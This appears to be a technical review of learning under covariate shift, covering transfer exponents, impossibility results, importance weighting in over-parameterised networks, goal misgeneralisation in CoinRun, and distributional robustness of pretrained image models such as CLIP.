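If a relation is smooth, a model can learn about an input from training examples near it, even if none lie exactly there. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, therefore compare the two distributions over whole neighbourhoods. Let P(x, r) and Q(x, r) be the shares of training and deployment inputs within a distance r of x, and let Δ be the greatest distance between any two inputs. The transfer exponent is the smallest γ for which some constant C > 0 satisfies

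P(x, r) ≥ C × (r/Δ)^γ × Q(x, r)

at every deployment input x and for every r up to Δ. If the importance weights have an upper limit, γ is 0. A larger γ means that training inputs become scarce more quickly as one looks closer to some deployment input.

Suppose the deployment inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the training density is proportional to |x|^γ. With γ = 2, 10% of deployment inputs but only 0.1% of training inputs lie within 0.1 of zero. Within 0.01 of zero, the shares are 1% and one in a million. The mean of w² is infinite here, so the effective sample size is zero, but a model can still learn a smooth relation near zero from examples a little further away. Conversely, the mean of w² can be finite while γ is infinite, as Ma and colleagues note for two normal distributions with the same centre and different spreads.

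Deployment inputs may also have fewer dimensions than training inputs. If training inputs fill a cube and deployment inputs lie on a plane through it, P(x, r) shrinks like r³ and Q(x, r) like r², so γ = 1. In general, γ is the difference in dimension. Importance weights do not exist in this case, because the plane has zero probability in training. The exponent is asymmetric, because γ is infinite if training inputs lie on the plane and deployment inputs fill the cube. It is also infinite whenever some deployment inputs lie at a distance from all training inputs.

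Kpotufe and Martinet prove how γ affects classification with two classes. Suppose the probability of each class changes at most in proportion to distance, and the deployment inputs are spread fairly evenly over d dimensions. With n_p labelled training examples and n_q labelled deployment examples, the best achievable excess error in the worst case is proportional to

[n_p^((2+d)/(2+d+γ)) + n_q]^(−1/(2+d)).

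A simple method that takes a vote among the nearest labelled examples achieves this rate. The rate improves if few inputs have class probabilities close to 50%. The first term in the square brackets shows how many deployment labels the training data are worth. For d = 1, leaving out constants, the formula gives:

| Transfer exponent γ | Deployment labels worth as much as 100,000 training examples | Training data needed to halve the excess error |
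|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 8 times as much |
| 1 | 5,600 | 16 times as much |
| 2 | 1,000 | 32 times as much |
| 5 | 75 | 256 times as much |
| Infinite | 1 | No amount is enough |

Deployment labels improve the rate once their number exceeds the value in the second column. When γ is large, a few hundred can therefore help more than a huge training set. Unlabelled deployment inputs do not improve the rate, because the lower bound holds even when p(x) and q(x) are known exactly.

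Unlabelled inputs can still help decide which labels to collect. Kpotufe and Martinet adapt an algorithm that queries the label of a deployment input if fewer than half of that input's nearest neighbours are labelled. The algorithm comes close to the best rate without being given γ, and it queries no labels if the training data are plentiful enough.

Additional smoothness cannot replace coverage. *Nearest-Neighbour Matching on Unbounded Supports and Covariate Shift Transfer* (2026) proves, for the related task of estimating the average output in deployment, that no number of bounded derivatives can make up for a poor transfer exponent. But γ is not always the right measure. According to *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds* (2025), applying it directly can miss the best possible rate when deployment inputs lie on or near a lower-dimensional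 surface.

The exponent also becomes infinite when the inputs have no upper or lower limit. Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, instead measures how large γ can be before the average of p(x)^(−γ) over the deployment inputs becomes infinite. On this measure, a higher γ is better.

The new theory also identifies cases where combining labeled training and deployment examples makes the error shrink at a faster rate than using either alone. Suppose inputs range from 1 upward, with a deployment density of 1/x² and a training density of 0.25/x^1.25, so large inputs are more common in training. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the squared error is 0.0022 with 10,000 training examples, 0.0025 with 160,000 deployment examples, and 0.0012 with both. Combining them helps because the training examples cover the large inputs that are rare in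 deployment, while the deployment examples cover the common small ones.

### Many inputs at once

Good overlap becomes much harder to get as the number of input variables grows. Suppose the training and deployment inputs are both normal, with independent coordinates of variance 1, but their means differ by a vector μ. The mean of w² is then exp(‖μ‖²), because each coordinate μ_i multiplies it by exp(μ_i²). The table shows the effect of a shift of 0.5 in every coordinate. The last column gives the highest accuracy any classifier can reach in telling training inputs from deployment inputs when there are equal numbers of each.

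| Coordinates | Mean of w² | Effective size of 1,000,000 examples | Best accuracy at telling the inputs apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 779,000 | 60% |
| 20 | 148 | 6,700 | 87% |
| 100 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 0.00001 | 99.4% |

The two distributions are similar in any single coordinate, but with 100 coordinates, even a million training examples are practically useless by this measure. The same shift hardly affects a linear regression that contains the true relation, since the trace that determines its error rises only from 100 to 125. How much the shift harms a model therefore depends heavily on how much the model family assumes.

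D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) derive a more general limit in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*. They study comparisons between treated and untreated patients, which need overlap for the same reason. If the two groups are equally large and every patient has between a 10% and a 90% chance of treatment given their characteristics, the ratio of the groups' densities lies between 1/9 and 9. If the characteristics are also uncorrelated and have variance 1, the difference between the groups' means can average at most 0.27 across 100 characteristics and 0.027 across 10,000. The limit is looser if the characteristics are strongly correlated.

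Recording hidden variables can reduce overlap, since each one adds an input. D'Amour and colleagues point out that flexible methods are highly sensitive to poor overlap.

High dimension is a problem when many small differences between the two distributions add up. The problem is smaller if they differ in only a few respects. If only one of the 100 coordinates shifts by 0.5, the mean of w² is 1.28, the same as in one dimension.

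### What covariate shift alone cannot guarantee

All these rates assume some smoothness. Without it, or something else to connect one input with another, covariate shift guarantees very little. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, consider methods that receive labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs, but no deployment labels. They examine three assumptions:

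1. The relation between input and output stays the same.
2. The two input distributions are close, in the sense that they give similar probabilities to any region where two classifiers in the family disagree.
3. Some classifier in the family has a low error in both settings.

An earlier theorem shows that the second and third assumptions together are enough for learning. Ben-David and colleagues prove that the first assumption cannot replace either of them.

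One of their examples places points at small, equal intervals along a line. The training inputs are the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the deployment inputs are the even-numbered points, all with label 1. The classifiers in the family split the line at a threshold. As in Ben-David's earlier objection, the relation counts as fixed because no input occurs in both settings. The distributions are also close, because any stretch of the line contains nearly equal shares of each. But a model that fits the training data predicts 0 everywhere and is wrong on almost every deployment input.

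No method can avoid this, because the data would be the same if the even-numbered points had label 0. A method's error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or higher.

The theorems concern the worst case, in which labels can flip between neighbouring points. The example would be impossible if the probability of label 1 could change only slightly from one point to the next, so the theorems are compatible with the positive results of Kpotufe and Martinet. But the theorems show that those results depend as much on smoothness as on the stable relation between inputs and labels.

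Overlap alone does not solve the problem either. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a later result by Ben-David and Urner for a case where inputs are at most about twice as common in deployment as in training. Even then, the VC dimension, a standard measure of a model family's richness, is not enough to determine how many examples a method needs.

Ben-David and colleagues also give an example in which weighting can make the model right or wrong on every deployment input. Training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. Deployment inputs all lie above 0.9. The family again consists of thresholds, with label 1 below and label 0 above. Unweighted fitting puts the threshold at 0.7 and gets every deployment input wrong, while weighted fitting moves it to 1 and gets every one right. If the deployment labels are reversed,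 so that covariate shift no longer holds, these results are reversed too, even though the method has the same data in both cases. A flexible family that learned the training relation exactly would succeed and fail in the same cases as weighting.

### Structure that permits extrapolation

A model can predict accurately without full coverage of the deployment inputs if it makes the right assumptions about how inputs combine. Suppose a crop yields 10 tonnes with neither fertiliser nor irrigation, 13 with fertiliser alone and 15 with irrigation alone. A model that assumes the two effects add will predict 18 tonnes with both, and it will be right if they do, even though the training data contain no such field. If each makes the other more effective, the prediction will be too low, and no one could detect the error from the training data.

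Dong and Ma (2023), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, study functions of the form f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, where each part can be any function of its own inputs. They prove that such models can extrapolate to new combinations of features if the feature covariance is well-conditioned, which rules out nearly redundant features. In the crop example, if every training field had either both treatments or neither, the data would show the treatments' joint effect but not how much each contributed. The theorem covers shifts that change the combinations a lot but each feature's own distribution only a little. Some such restriction is necessary, since Dong and Ma note that even two-layer neural networks have no guarantee outside the training range without further assumptions.

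Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Learning under Heterogenous Distribution Shift*, also assume that the true relation is a sum, with one part that depends on a simple feature and another on a complex one. Let B_both be the largest importance weight for the pair of features and B_complex the largest weight for the complex feature alone. The deployment error is then at most

2 × (B_both × the simple part's training error + B_complex × the total training error).

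Suppose B_both is 100, B_complex is 2, and the total training error is 0.01, of which the simple part contributes 0.0005. The usual bound multiplies the total error by B_both, which gives 1. The new bound gives 2 × (100 × 0.0005 + 2 × 0.01) = 0.14. The improvement depends on learning the simple part much more accurately than the complex one. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that unweighted fitting does this under conditions that include the complex part being flexible enough to compensate for errors in the simple part that can be predicted from the complex feature.

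They also tested neural networks on simulated data, three image datasets and a simulated robot arm, and found that performance fell less when the simpler feature shifted. The robot arm had to push an object, and both the object's mass and the damping of the arm's joints varied. Mass counted as the simpler feature because a network predicted the arm's motion more accurately when only mass varied. Success rates fell less when the spread of masses increased than when the spread of damping did. Evidence from one image dataset is harder to interpret because the complex feature was the type of bird the network had to identify, so changing how often each type appeared was a label shift.

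Low-degree polynomials can extrapolate even further. Kalavasis, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024) prove in *Transfer Learning Beyond Bounded Density Ratios* that these polynomials can transfer whenever the deployment distribution is log-concave (as the normal distribution is) and p(x)/q(x) has an upper limit. For example, the training inputs can be a 10% slice of a normal distribution and the deployment inputs the whole of it, so that 90% of deployment inputs fall where there is no training data.

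### Checking overlap without labels

Overlap concerns only the inputs, so it can be checked with unlabelled data. One way is to measure how accurately the classifier used to estimate importance weights separates equal numbers of fresh training and deployment inputs. D'Amour and colleagues prove that if every input has between a probability η and 1 − η of coming from either group, no classifier can be more than 1 − η accurate, so high accuracy proves that overlap is poor. An upper bound on the importance weights is enough to limit accuracy too. If no weight exceeds B, any region that contains all the deployment inputs also contains at least 1/B of the training inputs, and no classifier can be more than 1 − 1/(2B) accurate. An accuracy of 95% therefore means that some weights are at least 10.

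Low accuracy is weaker evidence, because the classifier may be bad, and even the best possible one scores close to 50% when the gap is small. If 1% of deployment inputs are of a kind that never occurs in training and the rest are distributed like the training inputs, the best possible accuracy is only 50.5%. Such a gap can add at most one point to the overall error rate, but that may matter a great deal if the 1% are all patients with the same rare condition. High accuracy can also be a false alarm if the inputs differ only in something irrelevant, like the corner pixel in Corfield's example.

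A more local check is to measure the distance from each deployment input to its nearest training inputs and compare it with the usual distances among training inputs. This identifies the inputs that lack coverage, which are good candidates for labelling. However, the result depends on the measure of distance. For example, two medical scans can be nearly identical pixel by pixel but differ in a small area that matters for the diagnosis.

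*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) turns this kind of check into a formal guarantee. An algorithm receives labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs, and either rejects them or returns a classifier with nearly optimal deployment error. It must accept with high probability when the two input distributions are equal, so an algorithm that always rejects does not qualify. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to neural networks and numerical outputs. Its guarantee depends on the lowest combined error that any single model in the family achieves in training and deployment. If the relation between input and output has changed, that error may be large, and the algorithm can accept the data but return a bad model.

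## Neural networks that can fit every training example

An over-parameterised neural network can usually fit its training data exactly in many different ways. As in the drug trial where every patient took the same dose, the data provide no basis for choosing between these fits, so the training procedure determines which one the network learns.

The same thing happens in a linear model with three parameters and two training examples. Suppose the model predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃, and the output is 3 at both training inputs, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The parameters (3 − c, 3 − c, c) fit both examples for any number c. At the new input (0, 0, 1), the model predicts c, which can be any number.

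Gradient descent, the standard training method, starts from some initial parameters and repeatedly changes them slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In a linear model, each change is a sum of multiples of the training inputs, so parameters that start at zero always have the form (a, b, a + b). The only parameters of that form that fit both examples are (1, 1, 2), so the trained model predicts 2 at the new input. If training starts from (0, 0, 3), which already fits both examples, the parameters don't change and the model predicts 3.

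### Importance weights fade during training

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether importance weights influence this choice. In their main experiment, they trained networks with five convolutional layers to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They trained a separate network with each of 17 weightings of the two classes, from 256:1 to 1:256, for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). They then measured the share of test images each network classified as dogs.

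Early in training, this share depended strongly on the weights. The effect then faded, and for most ratios the share eventually became indistinguishable from the share without weighting. The same happened on images of CIFAR-10's other eight classes. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The first figure uses majority votes over nine runs, which removes some random variation, so the two figures are not fully comparable. Still, they make a large effect of the weights unlikely.

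These weights all depended on the class, as in a correction for label shift. But if the image alone determines the label, as with a clear photograph of a cat, a change in the share of cats is also a covariate shift, and every image in a class has the same importance weight w(x). The best classifier is then the same under any weighting, so one could argue that there was nothing for the weights to correct.

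Byrd and Lipton therefore repeated the experiment after flipping 5% of the training labels in each class, which should make the weights matter a great deal. A clear picture of a cat now has a 95% chance of being labeled "cat" and a 5% chance of being labeled "dog". If dog examples count more than 19 times as much as cat examples, the classifier with the lowest expected weighted loss labels every image "dog". But the trained networks fitted the wrong labels along with the right ones, and the weights again made little difference. Weights can therefore have little effect on networks that fit every training example, even when they should change the predictions. This goes beyond Shimodaira's result that a well-specified model does not need weights.

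Adding L2 regularisation, a penalty on the sum of squared parameters, restored part of the effect of weighting the loss, but dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, did not. Relying on L2 regularisation makes it awkward to correct a shift, because the strength of the correction then depends on the strength of a penalty unrelated to q(x)/p(x). Removing training images from one class changed the predictions, and weighting the loss did not undo that change.

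The effect of the weights can also take a long time to fade. When Byrd and Lipton trained BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases, its predictions under the more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle. People typically train BERT on such a task for three or four epochs. Weights may therefore affect predictions in ordinary practice, but how much depends on when training stops.

*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025), a small replication, largely agrees on class weights. Vo also tried weights that differ within a class, training networks to separate animals from vehicles after changing the proportions of cats to dogs and of cars to trucks. This would have been a more direct test of covariate shift, but all three models scored about 50%, no better than guessing, so the experiment provides no evidence about the effect of the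 weights.

### Why the weights fade

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain the fading through the shape of the loss. Label the two classes 1 and −1, and define an example's margin m as its label times the model's score, so that a positive margin means a correct classification. When m is large, the log-loss is close to e^(−m). An importance weight w changes this to

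w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w)).

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as lowering the example's margin by log 256, or about 5.5. If the data are separable, meaning that the model can classify every training example correctly, larger parameters always reduce the loss. Gradient descent therefore keeps enlarging them, and as the margins grow without limit, a fixed shift of 5.5 matters less and less.

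In a linear model, the boundary between the classes tends towards the maximum-margin separator, which is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* why weights cannot move this separator. Giving an example a weight of 3 is equivalent to including it three times, and repeating a point does not change which line lies farthest from the nearest points.

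Take one example of class 1 at (1, 0) and one of class −1 at (0, −1), with the score θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂. The two margins are θ₁ and θ₂, and the maximum-margin line through the origin is equally far from both points. Give the first point a weight of w and the second a weight of 1. With the loss e^(−m), very small steps and a start at zero, gradient descent gives

θ₁ = log(1 + wt) and θ₂ = log(1 + t),

where t is the number of steps times their size. The line's distance from the first point is θ₁/θ₂ times its distance from the second. The table shows this ratio for two weights.

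| Training time t | w = 4 | w = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.10 | 1.40 |
| 10¹² | 1.05 | 1.20 |
| Limit | 1 | 1 |

At first the line stays well away from the heavily weighted point, then it drifts extremely slowly back to the middle. Xu and colleagues prove that in linear models the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/log t for any positive, bounded weights. This fits Byrd and Lipton's observation that networks with extreme weights took longest to settle.

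The same argument explains why L2 regularisation and dropout have different effects. An L2 penalty stops the parameters from growing, so log w remains a sizeable part of the margin, whereas dropout does not penalise large parameters. If the data are not separable, some errors are unavoidable, and Xu and colleagues show that the importance weights then permanently affect where the boundary lies.

The result for neural networks is weaker. It assumes the network separates the data and has no bias terms (constants added inside the network). As the L2 penalty approaches zero, the smallest margin, measured after rescaling the parameters to a fixed length, tends to the same maximum under any weighting. But two networks with equally large margins on the training data could still classify inputs far from that data differently.

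### Losses that preserve the effect of weights

Wang and colleagues argue that importance weights lose their effect because of the exponential loss, not the number of parameters. For large margins, they replace e^(−m), where m is an example's margin, with 1/m^α. With α = 1, doubling every margin halves every example's loss, so a heavily weighted example keeps its share of the total loss as the parameters grow.

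In the two-point example, the ratio of distances then tends to the cube root of w instead of 1. It is about 1.6 for w = 4 and 6.3 for w = 256. The weights now have a lasting effect, but the ratio grows more slowly than the weight, so a ratio of 10 requires a weight of 1,000.

The same cube appears in Wang and colleagues' theorem about label shift. The theorem covers a linear classifier with far more input features than training examples, where one class is τ times as common as the other in training but equally common in deployment. If the centres of the two classes are far enough apart, giving the rarer class a weight close to τ³ makes the error go to zero as the problem grows. The maximum-margin classifier, by contrast, has an error of at least 1/8 when the imbalance is severe. The best weights here therefore differ from the ordinary importance weight of τ, which would make the weighted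 loss an unbiased estimate of the deployment loss.

They also tested the new loss on neural networks. One task was to tell cats from dogs after training on ten times as many cats. The other was to tell blond hair from dark in photographs of faces. The photographs fell into four groups by hair colour and sex, and the smallest group had only 33 training images. All groups were equally common in the test sets. The table gives the mean accuracy over ten runs.

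| Weights | End of training | Cats and dogs, log-loss | Cats and dogs, new loss | Hair, log-loss | Hair, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | After a perfect fit | 60.5% | 56.4% | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| Ordinary | After a perfect fit | 57.8% | 60.4% | 79.3% | 80.7% |
| Raised to a power | After a perfect fit | 57.4% | 63.0% | 78.7% | 82.7% |
| Ordinary | Early | 62.5% | 63.4% | 84.9% | 84.0% |
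| Raised to a power | Early | 61.2% | 63.5% | 85.1% | 85.9% |

With the new loss, weights raised to a power improve accuracy by 6.6 points on classifying cats and dogs and by 4.2 points on classifying hair colour, so weights can work in over-parameterised classifiers. With the log-loss, weights do not help once the classifier fits every training example.

The practical gain is more modest. On cats and dogs, the new loss with ordinary weights only matches the unweighted log-loss. Stopping training early helps about as much as changing the loss, and on hair colour it helps more. Discarding images until all groups are the same size is even simpler, and on hair colour it gave 72% accuracy in the worst group (with a standard error of almost nine points), compared with 53% for a tuned version of the new loss.

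### Regression and weights that change during training

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is unweighted fitting. They consider every method that trains on a weighted average of the losses, including methods whose weights change during training, such as distributionally robust optimisation, which keeps increasing the weight on the examples or groups with the highest losses.

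With squared loss, weighting the examples in the three-parameter model at the start of this section changes how much each one contributes to a training step, but the parameters still have the form (a, b, a + b). The only perfect fit of that form is (1, 1, 2), so every weighting that reaches a perfect fit ends there. Zhai and colleagues prove the same result for linear models whose training inputs are linearly independent, meaning that no input is a sum of multiples of the others. They extend it to very wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models during training, provided the example weights converge to positive values. The difference between the weighted and unweighted networks' predictions then approaches zero as the width grows.

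An L2 penalty changes this only if it is strong enough to make the training fit noticeably worse. If the training error still falls below some small ε, the predictions of the weighted and unweighted models differ by at most a constant times √ε. Importance weights are therefore unlikely to have much effect when a light penalty still allows a nearly perfect fit.

The two papers' conclusions conflict less than their titles suggest. Zhai and colleagues accept the result on slowly decaying losses and list such losses among promising remedies. That remedy applies to classification, where the loss keeps falling as margins grow. Squared loss reaches its minimum at any perfect fit, so it has no tail to reshape. Neither paper's theory covers networks that learn substantially new internal features, which may be the ones that matter most in practice.

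Zhai and colleagues conclude that the final model depends on the training examples and the starting point. They suggest collecting more data or starting from a network already trained on a large dataset. In the three-parameter model, a different starting point changed the prediction from 2 to 3.

### When more parameters reduce the effect of a shift

If weights have so little influence, the behavior of unweighted networks under a shift matters more. In *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions*, Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington calculate this behavior exactly for a simplified network. Its first layer consists of random features, which are fixed functions of the inputs with randomly chosen parameters, and training adjusts only the final layer. The inputs are normally distributed with the same mean and total variance in training and deployment, but the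 variance is spread differently across directions. The true relation between inputs and outputs is linear, and the training outputs contain noise.

The analysis begins with ordinary linear regression, where the earlier trace formula again gives a shift's effect on error. If λ is the training variance in a given direction and r is the deployment variance there, the excess error is proportional to the average of r/λ over all directions. Suppose λ is 2 in a third of the directions and 1/2 in the rest. Without a shift, the average is 1. If the deployment variances are instead 1/3 and 4/3, respectively, the average rises to 1.83 because the inputs now vary most in the directions where the training data were least informative. If they are 8/3 and 1/6, it falls to 0.67. The total variance is the same in all three cases. The paper calls the first shift hard and the second easy.

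With random features, a harder shift again increases the error, as long as the noise is not too large. The error peaks when the number of features equals the number of training examples, where the model can only just fit them all. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that, beyond this point, adding features to a model without a penalty never increases its error, with or without a shift, and never widens the gap between the error with a shift and the error without one.

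Beyond the peak, the error with a shift is also a linear function of the error without one, and the slope is at least 1 for a hard shift. If the slope is 1.5, adding enough features to reduce the error on familiar inputs by 0.10 reduces the error in deployment by 0.15.

This result is consistent with the earlier example, in which adding x² and x³ to a straight line greatly increased the error under a shift, because the conditions differ. In that example, the deployment inputs lay ten standard deviations from the training mean, and the models had far fewer parameters than examples. Here the two distributions share a mean, and the improvement begins only once the model can fit every training example. Part of the error also comes from the random choice of features, and this part averages out as their number grows. The theorem is good evidence that adding parameters need not make a model more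 fragile, but it does not show that the remaining error is small, and it does not cover networks that learn their own features.

Overfitting can also do more harm after a shift. A model that fits noisy outputs perfectly must also fit the noise. Suppose a linear model has 100 training examples with a noise variance of 1, one input that matters, and 10,000 irrelevant inputs that each vary slightly. Gradient descent from zero fits the noise by giving small coefficients to the irrelevant inputs. On new inputs from the training distribution, these coefficients add a squared error of only about 100/10,000 = 0.01. If the irrelevant inputs vary ten times as widely in deployment, the added error is 100 times as large, or about 1, as much as the noise itself. More parameters help here too, since spreading the same total variance over 100,000 irrelevant inputs would reduce the added error to about 0.1.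 Importance weights would not change the fit, for the reason that Zhai and colleagues give.

### A game in which two goals fit equally well

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied the choice between perfect fits in reinforcement learning, where a system called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. They used CoinRun, a simple video game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent's character starts at the left of each level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward.

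In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, so going to the coin and going to the right earned the same reward. The levels varied widely in other ways, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random. The trained agent still avoided obstacles, but it generally went past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation because the agent's skills carry over to the new levels but its apparent goal is wrong.

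The coin gives the same reward wherever it is, so the relation between what happens in the game and the reward has not changed. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) that always seeks the coin would also have fitted the training levels perfectly. The failure occurred because the training levels didn't cover other coin positions and the training procedure produced the other policy.

Further tests checked whether the agent had learned to go right or to go to the wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent passed through it all 114 times it got there. The agent's critic, which estimates future reward and guides the policy's learning, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference to them. The policy and the critic had thus learned different substitutes for the coin, although they were trained together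 on the same levels.

In another of their games, agents learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They went to the gem 89% of the time. Colour and shape had predicted the reward equally well in training, so the agents could not have learned from the reward which one the designers meant.

### What later work found

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels. The agent got the coin in 59.1% of the test levels, but a policy that kept moving right and jumped at random got it in 55.5%. They think the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

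They then used a proprietary algorithm from their company, Aligned AI, to compare the training levels with unrewarded play in 50 new ones. It produced two candidate goals, corresponding to reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person chose between them by looking at two pictures, and the agent then trained on the new levels with the chosen goal as its reward. It got the coin in 71.7% of the test levels, compared with 65.4% for an agent that pursued the average of the two goals without the person's choice. The company was testing its own product on a single game. Even so, the result illustrates how much a single deployment label can help when the training data have already narrowed the possible goals to two.

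More varied training levels are a simpler remedy. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Those levels create enough overlap with deployment that no importance weight exceeds 50, whereas without them the weights of most deployment levels are undefined.

In a CoinRun replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents learned to collect coins anywhere in the level, even though the coins in training appeared only in the rightmost 20%. That was apparently enough variation to make "go to the right" a worse fit than "go to the coin". Agents needed more variation in mazes, where Langosco and colleagues trained them to find cheese near the upper right corner. They kept relying on the cheese's location until the region where it could appear was quite large.

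Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few informative levels may not be enough. Training never finds the exact optimum, so suppose it stops once the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within 0.01 of the best possible. If the two goals conflict in only 0.5% of training levels, a policy that perfectly pursues the wrong goal loses at most 0.005, so training can stop with that policy. The same policy can fail almost everywhere in deployment if the goals conflict in almost every level there. The theorem shows only that training can end with such a policy. CoinRun's success with 2% suggests that whether it does depends on which policies the training procedure tends to produce.

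One remedy is to train on the levels where the agent has the greatest regret, meaning its score falls furthest short of the best achievable. If the agent heads for the corner of a maze regardless of where the cheese is, an adversary that designs the levels moves the cheese away from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within 0.01 of the optimum by this standard is also within 0.01 of the best possible average score for any deployment mix of the available levels. In their experiments with simple grid worlds, existing methods of this kind were more robust than training on randomly drawn levels but still sometimes failed.

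The guarantee holds only if the designers can create levels in which the goals conflict and give the correct reward there. The agent then gets training examples it would otherwise rarely or never see. Reweighting a fixed training set cannot provide these, even when an adversary chooses the weights.

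## How large pretrained models perform on new kinds of input

The simplest remedy in CoinRun was to train on more varied levels. Developers of large models also vary the training data, but on a far greater scale. They first train a model on hundreds of millions of images, or on much of the text on the web, and then adapt it to particular tasks. These pretrained models often perform better on unusual inputs than earlier models did, which seems to support the claim that a flexible model with enough data needs no correction for covariate shift.

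A large pretrained model may do well on seemingly new kinds of input for either of two reasons. Its size and additional training data may have helped it learn the relation between input and output more accurately, so that it also does well on kinds of input missing from its training data. Or the training data may have included the supposedly new inputs, in which case the model could still fail on inputs that really are new. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment has to vary the model or the amount of data while keeping the kinds of training input fixed, or vary the kinds of training input while keeping the model and the amount of data fixed.

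### A second test set for ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of web photographs in 1,000 categories, and for years it was the standard test of image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second test set of 10,000 photographs, ImageNet-V2. They matched the original's categories, photo-sharing site, time period and instructions to paid annotators as closely as they could. Every model they tested was less accurate on the new photographs, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Sampling error was only about one point.

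One suspicion was that researchers had tuned their models to the old test set over the years. In that case the newest models should have lost the most. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and their accuracies followed a simple formula:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

A model with 60% accuracy on the original photographs loses 13.6 points on the new ones, and a model with 80% loses 11.4, so 20 points of extra accuracy reduce the loss by only 2.2 points. Recht and colleagues think the new photographs were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of their candidate photographs, the models almost regained their original accuracy.

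This is close to a pure covariate shift, because the labels are annotators' judgments of the images. Ambiguous photographs are an exception. They enter the test set only if enough annotators accept the proposed label, and a slightly different cleaning process can give them different labels.

Most of the fall is probably excess risk. Harder photographs could also have a higher unavoidable error, but *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that people do about equally well on both test sets.

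### What larger models and more of the same data achieve

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern in many other shifts. They trained more than 3,000 models. Within each comparison, they fixed the training distribution and varied nearly everything else, including model type, model size, training length and the number of examples.

On most of the shifts, accuracy on familiar inputs predicted accuracy on new ones almost perfectly. Across 219 ImageNet models, accuracy on ImageNet accounted for 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-V2. This figure uses rescaled accuracies, in which the step from 98% to 99% counts about eleven times as much as the step from 50% to 51%. The pattern also held for satellite images from later years and for wildlife photographs from cameras in new places. Nearest-neighbour methods and logistic regression followed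 the same linear relationship as large neural networks.

A larger model, longer training or a larger sample from the same source moved a model along the line but not above it. Flexibility and more data of the same kind therefore help on new inputs, but only as much as one would expect from the improvement on familiar ones. This resembles the theorem by Tripuraneni and colleagues, in which the error with a shift is a linear function of the error without one.

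The pattern broke down badly for images of tissue from breast cancer patients. The task was to decide whether a small patch of tissue contained a tumour, and the test patches came from a hospital not in the training data. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and scanned the tissue. Neither affects whether a patch contains a tumour, so this looks like a nearly pure covariate shift.

Models that were 95% accurate on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on the new one. Averaging each type of model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Training on artificially altered copies of the images reduced it a lot, but pretraining on ImageNet did not make accuracy on the familiar hospitals a better predictor of accuracy on the new one. Because some models did well on the new hospital, the model family must have contained a good solution,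 but the training data did not distinguish it from worse ones, much as in CoinRun.

### Why CLIP was more robust

The first models to score clearly above the line on ImageNet-V2 were trained on both images and text. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match 400 million web images with their captions. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". Its accuracy falls by about 6 points on ImageNet-V2, compared with 12 for most ImageNet models. If a model scores 75% on the old test set, the formula above predicts 63% on the new one, so a model that scores 69% instead is six points above the line. Researchers call this vertical distance "effective robustness".

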